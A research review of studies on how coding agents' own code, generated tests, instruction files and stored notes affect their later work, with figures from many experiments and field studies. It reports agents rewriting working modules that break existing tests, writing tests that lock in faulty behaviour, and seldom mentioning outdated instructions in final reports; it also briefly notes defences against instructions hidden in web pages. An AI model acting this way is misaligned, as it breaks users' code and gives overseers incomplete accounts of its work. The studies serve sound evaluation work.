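CodeThread filters out rewritten functions that break existing tests, although an agent in ordinary use would have to work with them. Pan and colleagues left the agent's failures in place. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects and ran five coding systems on them, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran each of the two later tasks from both the developers' history and the agent's own, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

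Agents solved the new task 5.6 points less often when they started from their own history (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), close to the average in CodeThread. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. On the opening task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, which gives a rough idea of how much chance contributes.

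Nearly all of the cost came from projects that already failed a test from an earlier task:

| Agent's inherited code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | New task solved and all earlier tests passing, from developers' history → own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7% → 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | 54.3% → 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6% → 19.6% |

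The fall from 23.7% to 1.9% overstates the harm because this measure, like SlopCodeBench's strict rate, counts old failures again. The 7.6-point figure doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the new task. However, in 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next task started from missing work rather than faulty code. When Pan and colleagues counted only inherited code that ran and gave wrong results, the difference was 4.4 points.

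These figures allow a crude estimate of feedback strength. Projects in the failing group had one or two failed tasks, and their next task was 7.6 percentage points less likely to succeed, so each earlier failure added between 0.04 and 0.08 expected failures to the next task. The estimate is above zero, although it is measured in failed tasks rather than faults and the sequences are very short.

For inherited code that passed every earlier test, Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent's version is as good a starting point as the developers'. The evidence is strongest for their stricter measure, which requires the new task to succeed and all earlier tests to keep passing. After they removed tasks that the earlier edits had already solved, the interval for that measure excluded a disadvantage of more than half a point. For the new task alone, the interval still included a disadvantage of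 nearly 4 points. They also tested whether properties of the agent's earlier edits, such as size and complexity, predicted when building on those edits hurt performance. They found none that did, though they had only 36 such cases.

### Tidy and untidy versions of the same program

Agent-written and human-written code differ in both behaviour and style, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) varied the style and tried to keep the behaviour fixed. Both authors work at SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, a program that flags maintainability problems in code. They defined cleanliness by SonarQube's warnings, so their employer would benefit from a finding that clean code helps agents.

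They built six pairs of repositories. For three pairs, they took tidy private code from SonarSource and had agents degrade it by copying logic, merging helper functions into the code that called them and adding code that never runs. In one project, the number of warnings rose from 94 to 2,825. For the other three, agents cleaned up public projects that had many warnings. Each program's tests had to keep passing throughout, though in some pairs the tests needed small changes because the internal structure they referred to had moved.

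Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks, most of which lead the agent through the parts of the code where the two versions differ most. The instructions describe only what a user could observe and name no files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each task ten times on each version, for 660 trials in all.

On average, the agent's work passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner version of the code and 92.1% on the messier one. With the cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, produced 8.5% fewer, and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

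The savings varied widely. On tasks that involved several modules, the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens with the cleaner code, but on tasks inside one dense region it used slightly more. In one Java library, the clean-up had replaced two switch statements, each hundreds of lines long, with short functions that had descriptive names. The agent could search for the right function and used 35% fewer input tokens. In another project, the clean-up left the main logic alone and added helper functions around it, which gave the agent more to read. Excluding six simple control tasks, the agent used fewer input tokens with the cleaner code on only 16 of the remaining 27 tasks. Among repeated runs of one task on one version, the most expensive typically cost about two and a half times as much as the cheapest.

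The unchanged pass rate is more believable because a seller of clean-up tools would want clean code to raise it. But an agent that already passes about 92% of the tests has little room to improve. Trivedi and Schmitt also did not check whether the agent broke the project's existing tests, so clean code might have prevented regressions that they did not count.

Style seems to matter more for weaker models. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked six models to refactor short Python programs from programming contests. They sorted the programs by CodeHealth, a measure of how hard code is for people to understand. Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, the company that developed the measure. The five models small enough to run on the researchers' own machines broke the tests 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points more often on unhealthy code than on healthy code.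 Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke them 16.0% of the time on unhealthy code and 13.2% on healthy code, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the same model ran inside Claude Code, it broke only 5.2% and 3.8%, but it mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, which carries little risk. Both Claude set-ups also worked on only 1,000 programs, compared with 5,000 for the smaller models, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

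### Human developers in untidy code

None of these studies measured whether agents write worse code when the code around them is untidy. *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (Levén, Broman and colleagues, 2022) tested this in people, through a controlled experiment with 29 developers. The broken windows theory comes from criminology and holds that visible disorder, such as a broken window, encourages further disorder. Programmers have long applied the idea to code, mostly based on anecdotes.

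The researchers wrote two small Java systems, one for booking rooms and one for commuter tickets, and made a second version of each with uninformative variable names and duplicated code wherever possible. The developers had to add a new type of room or ticket. Each developer received one system in its tidy version and the other in its untidy version, in random order, so the researchers could compare the same person's work on both kinds of code. The untidy versions did not force anyone to write bad code. The researchers received 51 solutions, with seven developers submitting only one.

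In the untidy system, a developer with ten years' experience was an estimated 102% more likely to duplicate existing logic instead of reusing it, and 458% more likely to give a new variable an uninformative name. SonarQube found 117% more problems in the new code even after the researchers excluded its rules on duplication, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Untidiness had no significant effect on whether people finished the task or how long they took.

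In interviews, some developers said that the bad names had discouraged them. Others said they had followed the existing style for consistency. One explained that "you think that someone else thought it should be this way". A few started cleaning up instead. In terms of the illustrative model, disorder raised both the feedback and the repair rate, and feedback had the larger effect in this experiment.

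The exact percentages deserve little weight because the sample was small and came largely from the researchers' own contacts, and the developers worked in a bare web editor without the usual search and renaming tools. The untidy versions were also bad throughout, while the quality of most real projects varies from one part to another. An agent would presumably not be discouraged by messy code, but it may well follow the existing style for consistency, as Lopopolo saw Codex do. Trivedi and Schmitt did not run SonarQube on their agents' finished work, which could have tested whether this happens.

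Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran an experiment similar to CodeThread with human developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. A second group of 75 developers then extended that code without AI. Those who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as the rest, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. However, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation), and it dates from late 2024, when most assistants suggested code and few worked alone. The second group also received only code that had passed the acceptance tests, so the experiment resembles the group in which Pan and colleagues found no clear harm.

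### Behaviour and style

Silent differences in behaviour may harm an agent's later work more than untidy style does, which would explain these results. In the SonarSource pairs, where both versions had to behave the same way, Claude succeeded as often on code with thousands more style warnings. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between structural erosion and later correctness. Pan and colleagues' agents, however, succeeded less often in projects where they inherited code that behaved incorrectly.

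A plausible reason for this is that an agent can work through a 250-line function by using more tokens, because everything it needs is in the code, but when code doesn't raise an error it should, as in the Lyon import, nothing prompts the agent to look further.

The two studies still disagree about inherited code that passes the existing tests. CodeThread's agents lost 5.5 points on average with such code, while Pan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.4 points in the comparable group, where the true loss could be zero. The tasks may explain some of this difference. In CodeThread, the agent rewrites whole functions and then immediately has to solve an issue that depends on them, so a difference that the tests missed has a good chance of affecting whether it succeeds. Pan and colleagues' tasks are typically small edits, and 55 of their 200 later tasks do not depend on the earlier ones. The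 studies also used different models, and GPT-5's result shows that not every model did worse in CodeThread.

A more direct experiment would take the agents' rewritten functions, restore only the developers' input checks and error handling, and run the later task again. If this recovered most of the lost points, the explanation would be right. CodeThread's regression can't establish this, because an agent that changes error handling may have misunderstood the function in other ways too.

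Even if the explanation is right, style and behaviour are not fully separate. Suppose an agent had copied the Lyon shop's price-reading code into three parts of the program. The duplication is only untidy until someone corrects one copy and misses the others, after which the program reads the same price in two different ways. The developers in Levén and colleagues' study duplicated more code when they inherited duplicated code, so this risk could grow with every task. An experiment with only one or two later tasks would probably end before the copies diverged.

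## Tests, instruction files and notes that agents write for later use

An agent relies on tests, instruction files and notes to judge what is true of a project and whether a task is finished, so an error in one of them can spread to parts of the project that were correct.

### Tests that protect a bug

In the Lyon example, the agent had no description of what the import should do, so it took the expected results for its test from the faulty code. When a new test fails, test-writing tools usually change or discard the test and leave the code alone. Because the finished test passes, nobody has a reason to examine it. Whoever later fixes the bug sees the test fail and has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

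Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often models write such tests. They took 145 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) from three large Python projects and planted small faults in the changed code, for instance by reversing a comparison. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the code before the pull request and the faulty code after it. It then wrote a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code:

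| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code (protects the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

A typical test generator keeps only tests that pass on the current code, so it would discard any that reveal a fault. Of the tests it would keep, between 11% and 29% require the faulty behavior. In one SciPy case, the planted fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the model wrote a test that expected the error.

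The researchers then planted the same faults in later versions of each project. At the end of the history they studied, 83–91% of the protecting tests still protected their fault. Most of the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Developers' tests caught 36% of the faults in SciPy at some point, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

Protecting tests count towards feedback strength, but these rates can't serve as values of b because they apply only when someone requests a test for the faulty lines. The experiment also used artificial faults and a small model that is now old. It didn't include any attempts to repair the bugs, so it doesn't show how often an agent would undo a correct fix because a bad test failed.

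Models can write much better tests if they know the intended behaviour. While selecting the faults, Charoosaei and colleagues showed a language model the correct and faulty versions of each function. Within eight attempts, it wrote tests that detected about 41% of the faults the developers' tests had missed in SciPy and Qiskit, and 72% in pandas. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a study of 24 Java repositories, found that even without that help, the expected results that models wrote could detect more faults than those from EvoSuite, an established test generator, although the models mostly recorded what the code did. In the Lyon case, a few original sales files with known totals would have given the agent something other than the code to test against.

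### Instruction files with a wrong rule

Suppose the agent had also added the line "Skip rows that cannot be read" to the project's AGENTS.md file. Months later, someone asks for a program that imports stock levels. The new session starts with the rule in the agent's context, so the agent builds it into the program before it has seen any stock data. The project now has two imports that skip rows, so the rule looks like an established convention.

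A rule can also become wrong because the code changes and nobody updates the file. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since their first commit. For their own experiment, they built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file conflicted with the conventions of the existing code. For example, a file might prescribe print statements for status messages while every module used a logging library. Other projects had the same conflict in reverse, so a model's own preference could not explain the results.

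Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the instruction file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex converted working modules to the file's convention in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 runs broke the project's original tests.

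Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive the two sources. An agent receives the instruction file as an instruction but sees code as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that agents don't follow instructions hidden in web pages. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no runs in which agents received the same rule as tool output.

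The researchers then added an instruction to the user's instruction file to follow the existing code whenever it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting modules. In all 40 projects, though, the file was the outdated source. If the Lyon project had a sound rule against hiding import errors, an agent following the added instruction would ignore that rule, because the existing import hides those errors.

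A conflict over style is visible in the finished code, but other outdated instructions leave no trace there. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real instructions that became wrong when developers moved code. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 a total of 22 bug-fixing tasks and ran each task with the outdated instruction, with a corrected one and with none, for a total of 732 runs.

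One of the outdated instructions was a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the system reported success because the agents had passed the output through a second program that shortens it. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. The agents usually noticed within a few steps and found the right folder. They fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs, the same number as with the corrected command.

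Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with either the outdated command or no instruction, and 5.8 with the corrected command. Haiku's runs varied too much to show a difference. Another instruction gave the location of a file that no task required, and no agent followed it.

None of the 732 runs ended with a corrected instruction file. Agents took an outdated path in 133 runs, but they mentioned the problem in the final report of only 21 of these and never suggested correcting the file. They had been asked only to fix a bug, so leaving the file uncorrected did not violate their instructions, but an agent in the next session would face the same problem. The outdated line seems to add a little work to every later task without creating further faults.

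### Benefits of instruction files

Agents' readiness to follow instructions also makes a good rule valuable. In an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, described by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents without a written standard chose the better of two ways to write a piece of code 33% of the time. They chose it 100% of the time when a standard prescribed it, and never when a standard prescribed the worse way.

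Ordinary instruction files have much smaller effects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Files the agents generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, but both differences could be chance. These files also raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 points, which could also be chance, but they did significantly better than the generated files in a direct comparison.

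The agents did follow these files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. The files also led them to search more and run more tests, which explains part of the cost. The generated files described the code as it stood just before each task, so these results show how little an up-to-date summary adds when the agent can read the code itself. The results don't measure what happens when an agent keeps revising its own file over many tasks.

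Efficiency results are mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no improvement in correctness from context files in three Python repositories, but one way of supplying them reduced unnecessary runs of the full test suite. Mehtiyev and colleagues also cite a study of 124 pull requests in which an agent typically finished sooner and produced less output when it had an AGENTS.md file.

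### Past solutions copied into new work

Some agents keep a searchable memory of finished tasks. If the Lyon import were in such a memory, an agent asked to import stock levels would retrieve it as a similar case, copy its error handler, and save the new program to memory as well. A search for the next import would then find two examples with the same fault.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and then handled 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under different rules for adding to its memory. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

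| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every solution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Solutions checked against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. Storing only solutions that had been checked against a known answer more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy. That agent is the most similar to a coding agent, but software teams seldom have a known answer to check against.

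To isolate the effect of stored errors, the researchers also had the driving agent retrieve the same past cases with its own solutions replaced by the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every solution, or only those a model had approved, it fell further behind the corrected version as it handled more tasks. This is direct evidence that an agent's stored mistakes can make its later work worse, and that the harm can increase over time. However, the agent did not edit a codebase, and its model is far behind current ones.

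Some agents store general rules instead of whole solutions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a bad rule may not remove its influence. Records of what the agent did while following the rule remain, and a model that later draws lessons from them can write the same rule again. They call this error reproduction. They found that rules whose predecessors were associated with failure were usually more likely to be associated with failure themselves, but caution that this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

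They also compared agents that stored the guidance they wrote with agents that wrote guidance for one task, then discarded it and kept only the records of what happened. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four comparisons. In a text-based game of household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

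Memory still helped overall. A basic agent with no memory succeeded on about 41% of tasks, averaged over three benchmarks and three models. Stored rules raised this to 49.0%, stored records to 53.5%, and records with temporary guidance to 59.9%. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with wrong ones. The drop from wrong rules is about one task, so this test is better evidence that correct rules help than that wrong rules harm.

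### Context collapse

Notes can also get worse when an agent drops correct information from them. To keep its notes short, an agent may rewrite all of them after each task. Any detail it leaves out is missing from the version it rewrites next time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call a severe loss of this kind context collapse. In their example, an agent working with simulated everyday apps had built up notes of 18,282 tokens and was 66.7% accurate. A rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and the agent became less accurate than it had been with no notes. To prevent this, they add or revise short, separate entries and remove duplicates instead of rewriting the whole text.

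Agents can also keep old versions of their notes. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) stored each change to an agent's notes with the reason for it, so that the agent could recover a rule it had overwritten. This raised accuracy by an average of only 1.5% on their benchmark, where the changes to the environment were not caused by the agent.

### Self-conditioning and fresh sessions

Within a session, a model's earlier mistakes stay in the conversation and can lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this effect, called self-conditioning, with a simple task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, it gets one of the words and has to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers scored each addition separately, so one wrong total did not automatically make later answers wrong.

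To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of a long conversation, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, probably because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and the most plausible continuation of a text full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

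Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Reasoning may offer less protection when a model has to engage with the faulty work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a set of questions about short programs fell from 75.8% to 54.9%. Most of the models still did worse when they were told outright that the solution was wrong.

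The strongest models in the study were much less affected. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, seeing one wrong solution changed GPT-5's accuracy by between +1 and −6 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so some of these differences may be chance. It is unclear how much of the effect remains in the successors to both models. The wrong solutions came from other models, so the experiment measured the influence of visible errors in general, not specifically of a model's own errors.

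Starting again without the failed attempt avoids the problem. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that a code model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 6.1 points higher when it tried again than when it reflected on its previous program. A model with 7 billion parameters did equally well either way, but it produced 2.5 times as much output when it reflected.

A fresh session has the same advantage, but it leaves the tests, instruction files and stored notes in place. Mehtiyev and colleagues started every run in a fresh container, but agents still followed the outdated test command almost every time. If an agent writes a mistaken conclusion into AGENTS.md before its session ends, later sessions receive it as an instruction, without the evidence that might have led them to doubt it.

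Starting a fresh session also discards useful knowledge, such as the cause of the Lyon crash. A one-line note that the import skipped prices with a decimal comma would probably have let the fourth session find the missing sales.

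## Studies of agent-written code in real repositories

Software tended to get worse with repeated editing long before agents began editing it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Meir Lehman began to formulate laws of software evolution. One of them holds that a program in use becomes more complex as people change it, unless they do extra work to keep it simple. In a 1994 lecture called *Software Aging*, David Parnas named two causes of decline. Some programs age because nobody adapts them to new needs, and others because people change them without understanding the original design. A coding agent in a fresh session is in much the same position as these people.

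*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of human-written code. Tufano and colleagues found that ordinary development often introduces code smells (signs of poor design), which can stay for a long time. Digkas and colleagues found that technical debt builds up mainly when developers add new code. Debt would therefore grow in a project that uses agents even if agents wrote exactly as people do. Field studies have to show more than growing debt, either that agents add it faster than people would have or that it makes later changes harder.

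### How long agents' issues last

Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit names one of five AI tools as author or co-author. They ran static analysis, which looks for problems in code without executing it, on the code before and after each commit. The commits introduced 484,366 issues, of which 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail and 4.7% were security risks. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issues, but those that did averaged more than 17 each.

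The most common issue was an overly broad exception handler, the kind of code that hid the missing sales in the Lyon example. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a handler that silently ignored any failure to load a metadata file. A commit fixed it within hours. In another project, firecrawl, Devin wrote code that passed a variable that did not exist, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. The bug remained for 42 days before it was fixed.

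The researchers then checked which issues were still present in the latest version of each project:

| Age of the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| All | 464,900 | 22.7% |

The oldest and newest issues remain at nearly the same rate, which suggests that developers either deal with an issue early or leave it alone, provided the age groups are otherwise similar. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, a much smaller share of the oldest would remain.

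These figures are evidence of persistence, the first of the three claims. In the illustrative model of accumulating faults, they relate to the repair rate r, not the feedback strength b. The number of surviving issues climbed from a few hundred in early 2025 to over 100,000 by February 2026, but the number of AI commits also rose sharply, and almost half of the commits were less than three months old. The curve would look much the same if the number of issues per commit and the share surviving had both stayed constant.

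A rise in new issues per commit would be a better sign of compounding. Dividing issues by commits gives about 1.2 for the oldest group, 1.6 and 1.4 for the next two, and 1.6 for the newest. That is a slight increase at most, and the mix of tools and projects may have changed over the same period.

The agents' commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. However, they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

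Liu and colleagues give no comparable figures for people, because developers often use AI without recording it, which makes a reliable human-only sample hard to build. The study therefore can't show that agents leave more debt than people do. The counts are also approximate, since two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The study also counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted the whole file, so some of the removals were not repairs.

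### Reverts and follow-up changes

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests from five agents with 4,027 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and collected every commit to that file over the next 90 days. A pull request counted as reverted if any of these commit messages indicated a revert.

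| Author | Median size (changed lines) | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and they differed in opposite directions, so an average over all "AI code" would hide the differences. It is unclear from the study whether the agents or the tasks people gave them caused these differences. For example, a team that uses Codex for small, well-defined fixes would see few reverts regardless of Codex's quality.

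The human and agent pull requests also come partly from different projects. The human ones come from 810 projects that also used agents, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests come from those projects. The revert figure for Codex alone is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them come from projects with no human baseline. Some of Codex's advantage may therefore be due to the projects that chose it. Reverts are also hard to detect from commit messages, which miss cases where someone rewrites faulty code without mentioning the fault.

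Kraishan measured other follow-up work as

churn = 100 × (later commits to the most-changed file) / (lines changed in the pull request)

Claude Code had the lowest churn, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. Most of that gap probably comes from dividing by the size of the pull request. If a typical human pull request (52 lines) and a typical Claude Code one (495 lines) were each followed by three commits, their churn would be 5.8 and 0.6. Without dividing by size, Claude Code's pull requests had only negligibly fewer later commits than people's. The result is still evidence against a large number of repairs to agents' code, at least within 90 days.

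Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people in popular Python projects. They too found that agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, though most of the differences could be due to chance.

### Results that depend on the counting

Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. They followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects, and recorded when a later commit first changed or deleted each line.

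The share of human lines that later commits changed depends on whether the count includes third-party code that developers had copied into a project and files that tools had generated. These files made up 34.1% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines, and developers tend to replace them all at once. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 50.3% of the human lines with these files included and 30.1% without them. The agents' figure was about 23% either way.

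The researchers then ran 88 versions of the analysis. Of these, 22 compared human code across projects with code from Devin, which works with less supervision than the other agents. When every line counted as independent evidence, 15 of the 22 showed that developers changed Devin's lines sooner than human ones. But a single commit that reorganises a file can change hundreds of lines, so those lines are not independent. Once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed Devin's lines changing sooner, no more than random labels would produce, and one showed them lasting longer. Comparisons within projects showed no difference, but with 31 projects they could have detected only a difference of about threefold or more.

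For the other four agents together, agents' lines lasted longer than human ones in 24 of 44 versions, and human lines lasted longer in one. GitHub Copilot accounts for most of this effect. Longer survival isn't necessarily a sign of quality, because developers also change good code to extend it, and the faulty line in the Lyon import would count as long-lived.

The reason for a change is more informative than its date, but the reason a study assigns also depends on its method. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found no uniformly higher maintenance burden for agents' code, but lines written by agents received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than lines written by humans. Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data. The rate of corrective changes was 32% lower for agents' code than for human code when they identified bug fixes with keyword rules, and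 37% higher when they used language models, but neither difference was statistically significant. After they corrected for the language models' mistakes, bug fixes made up about a quarter of the changes to both agents' code and human code.

Who wrote the code may matter less than where it ends up. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that a file's recent history was the best predictor of when it would next change, better than who had written it.

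### Who edits agents' code afterwards

Self-induced shift requires an agent to encounter code it wrote earlier. Rahman and colleagues found that this was uncommon in the projects they followed, where people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agent-written lines. When an agent did change those lines, it was nearly always the agent that had written them.

Devin typically returned to code it had written within three days of the merge, and in 14 of the 20 cases the researchers examined, it was continuing the original job or doing the next item in a series. Copilot typically returned after six weeks, and 14 of its 20 cases were separate maintenance, such as a new feature.

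Published figures also conflict on how often agents revise agent-written code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* attributes to agents nearly half of the changes that modified or deleted agent-written lines. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in which the agent that wrote a pull request also made 69.6% of the confirmed follow-up fixes. Fixes are a small part of all later changes, which may explain the higher figure. Agents' share of the work has also been growing quickly, so data that end in 2025 probably understate how often agents now inherit their own code.

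If people did most of the later editing, most of these results describe how agents' code affects people. A human developer who inherits code that swallows an error may remember the original crash or ask someone about it. The studies can support the claim that faults persist, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent's own edits degrade its later work.

### Cursor and later development speed

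Two studies from Carnegie Mellon University measure whole projects instead of single lines, which avoids having to determine who wrote each line. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the preceding months.

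The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose static analysis warnings rise from 100 to 150 in a project after it adopts Cursor, and from 100 to 120 in similar projects without Cursor over the same months. The rise to 120 would presumably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is the increase from 120 to 150, or 25%. For every month after adoption, the researchers predicted what each project would have looked like without Cursor and compared the prediction with what happened.

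The estimate is right only if the projects that adopted Cursor would otherwise have developed like those that didn't. He et al. checked that the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, but they couldn't rule out that some teams adopted Cursor just as they began a burst of new work, which would have raised complexity even without Cursor.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests. They separated projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that had already used an AI code editor. The table gives the average change after adoption. Italics mark results that could be due to chance.

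| Outcome | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | *+2.6%* | +36.3% | *+3.1%* |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +76.6% | *−6.3%* |
| Share of duplicated lines | *+7.0%* | *+7.9%* | *−0.9%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +17.7% | *+19.0%* |
| Complexity of the whole codebase | +41.6% | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain had disappeared after two months, while complexity and warnings stayed high. In the second study, complexity in the projects that already used an AI editor was above the expected level two months before they adopted the agent. The agent can't have caused that excess, so the 42.9% estimate is probably too high.

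The complexity figures are totals, so they also rise when a project gets bigger. After adjusting for codebase size, He and colleagues found that Cursor raised complexity by 9% and had no clear effect on warnings. Most of the added debt therefore came with added code, as Digkas and colleagues had found for code written by people.

The same analysis tested whether complexity slows later development, which is the closest that field research has come to observing a closed loop. A simple comparison would mislead, because a busy month produces both more code and more complexity. The researchers instead predicted the lines added in the following month from current complexity, earlier output, project size and whether the project used Cursor. To keep events in the current month from distorting the result, they relied on the part of current complexity that its values two and three months earlier could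 predict. Leaving out the other terms, the result was

log(lines added next month) = … − 0.718 × log(complexity)

The coefficient for warnings was −0.588. Doubling complexity would therefore reduce the lines added by about 39%, and doubling warnings would reduce them by about 33%. He et al. report reductions of 64.5% and 50.3%, but these don't follow from their coefficients.

Adopting Cursor raised complexity by 41.6%, which by this formula would cut later output by about 22%. In the same model, adoption nearly tripled the lines added. Complexity would have to rise more than fourfold to cancel that gain, so added complexity can't be the main reason it disappeared. He et al. agree, and think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. Projects kept some extra speed in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files.

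The links that He and colleagues measured form a loop that dampens itself, in which more code brings more complexity, and more complexity leads to less new code. They describe the result as a self-reinforcing cycle, but runaway growth would require existing complexity to make each new change more complex than it would otherwise have been, and they did not test that. The −0.718 figure is also an average over projects with and without Cursor, so it measures how complexity slows software projects in general. A drop in lines added isn't always a loss, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add very few.

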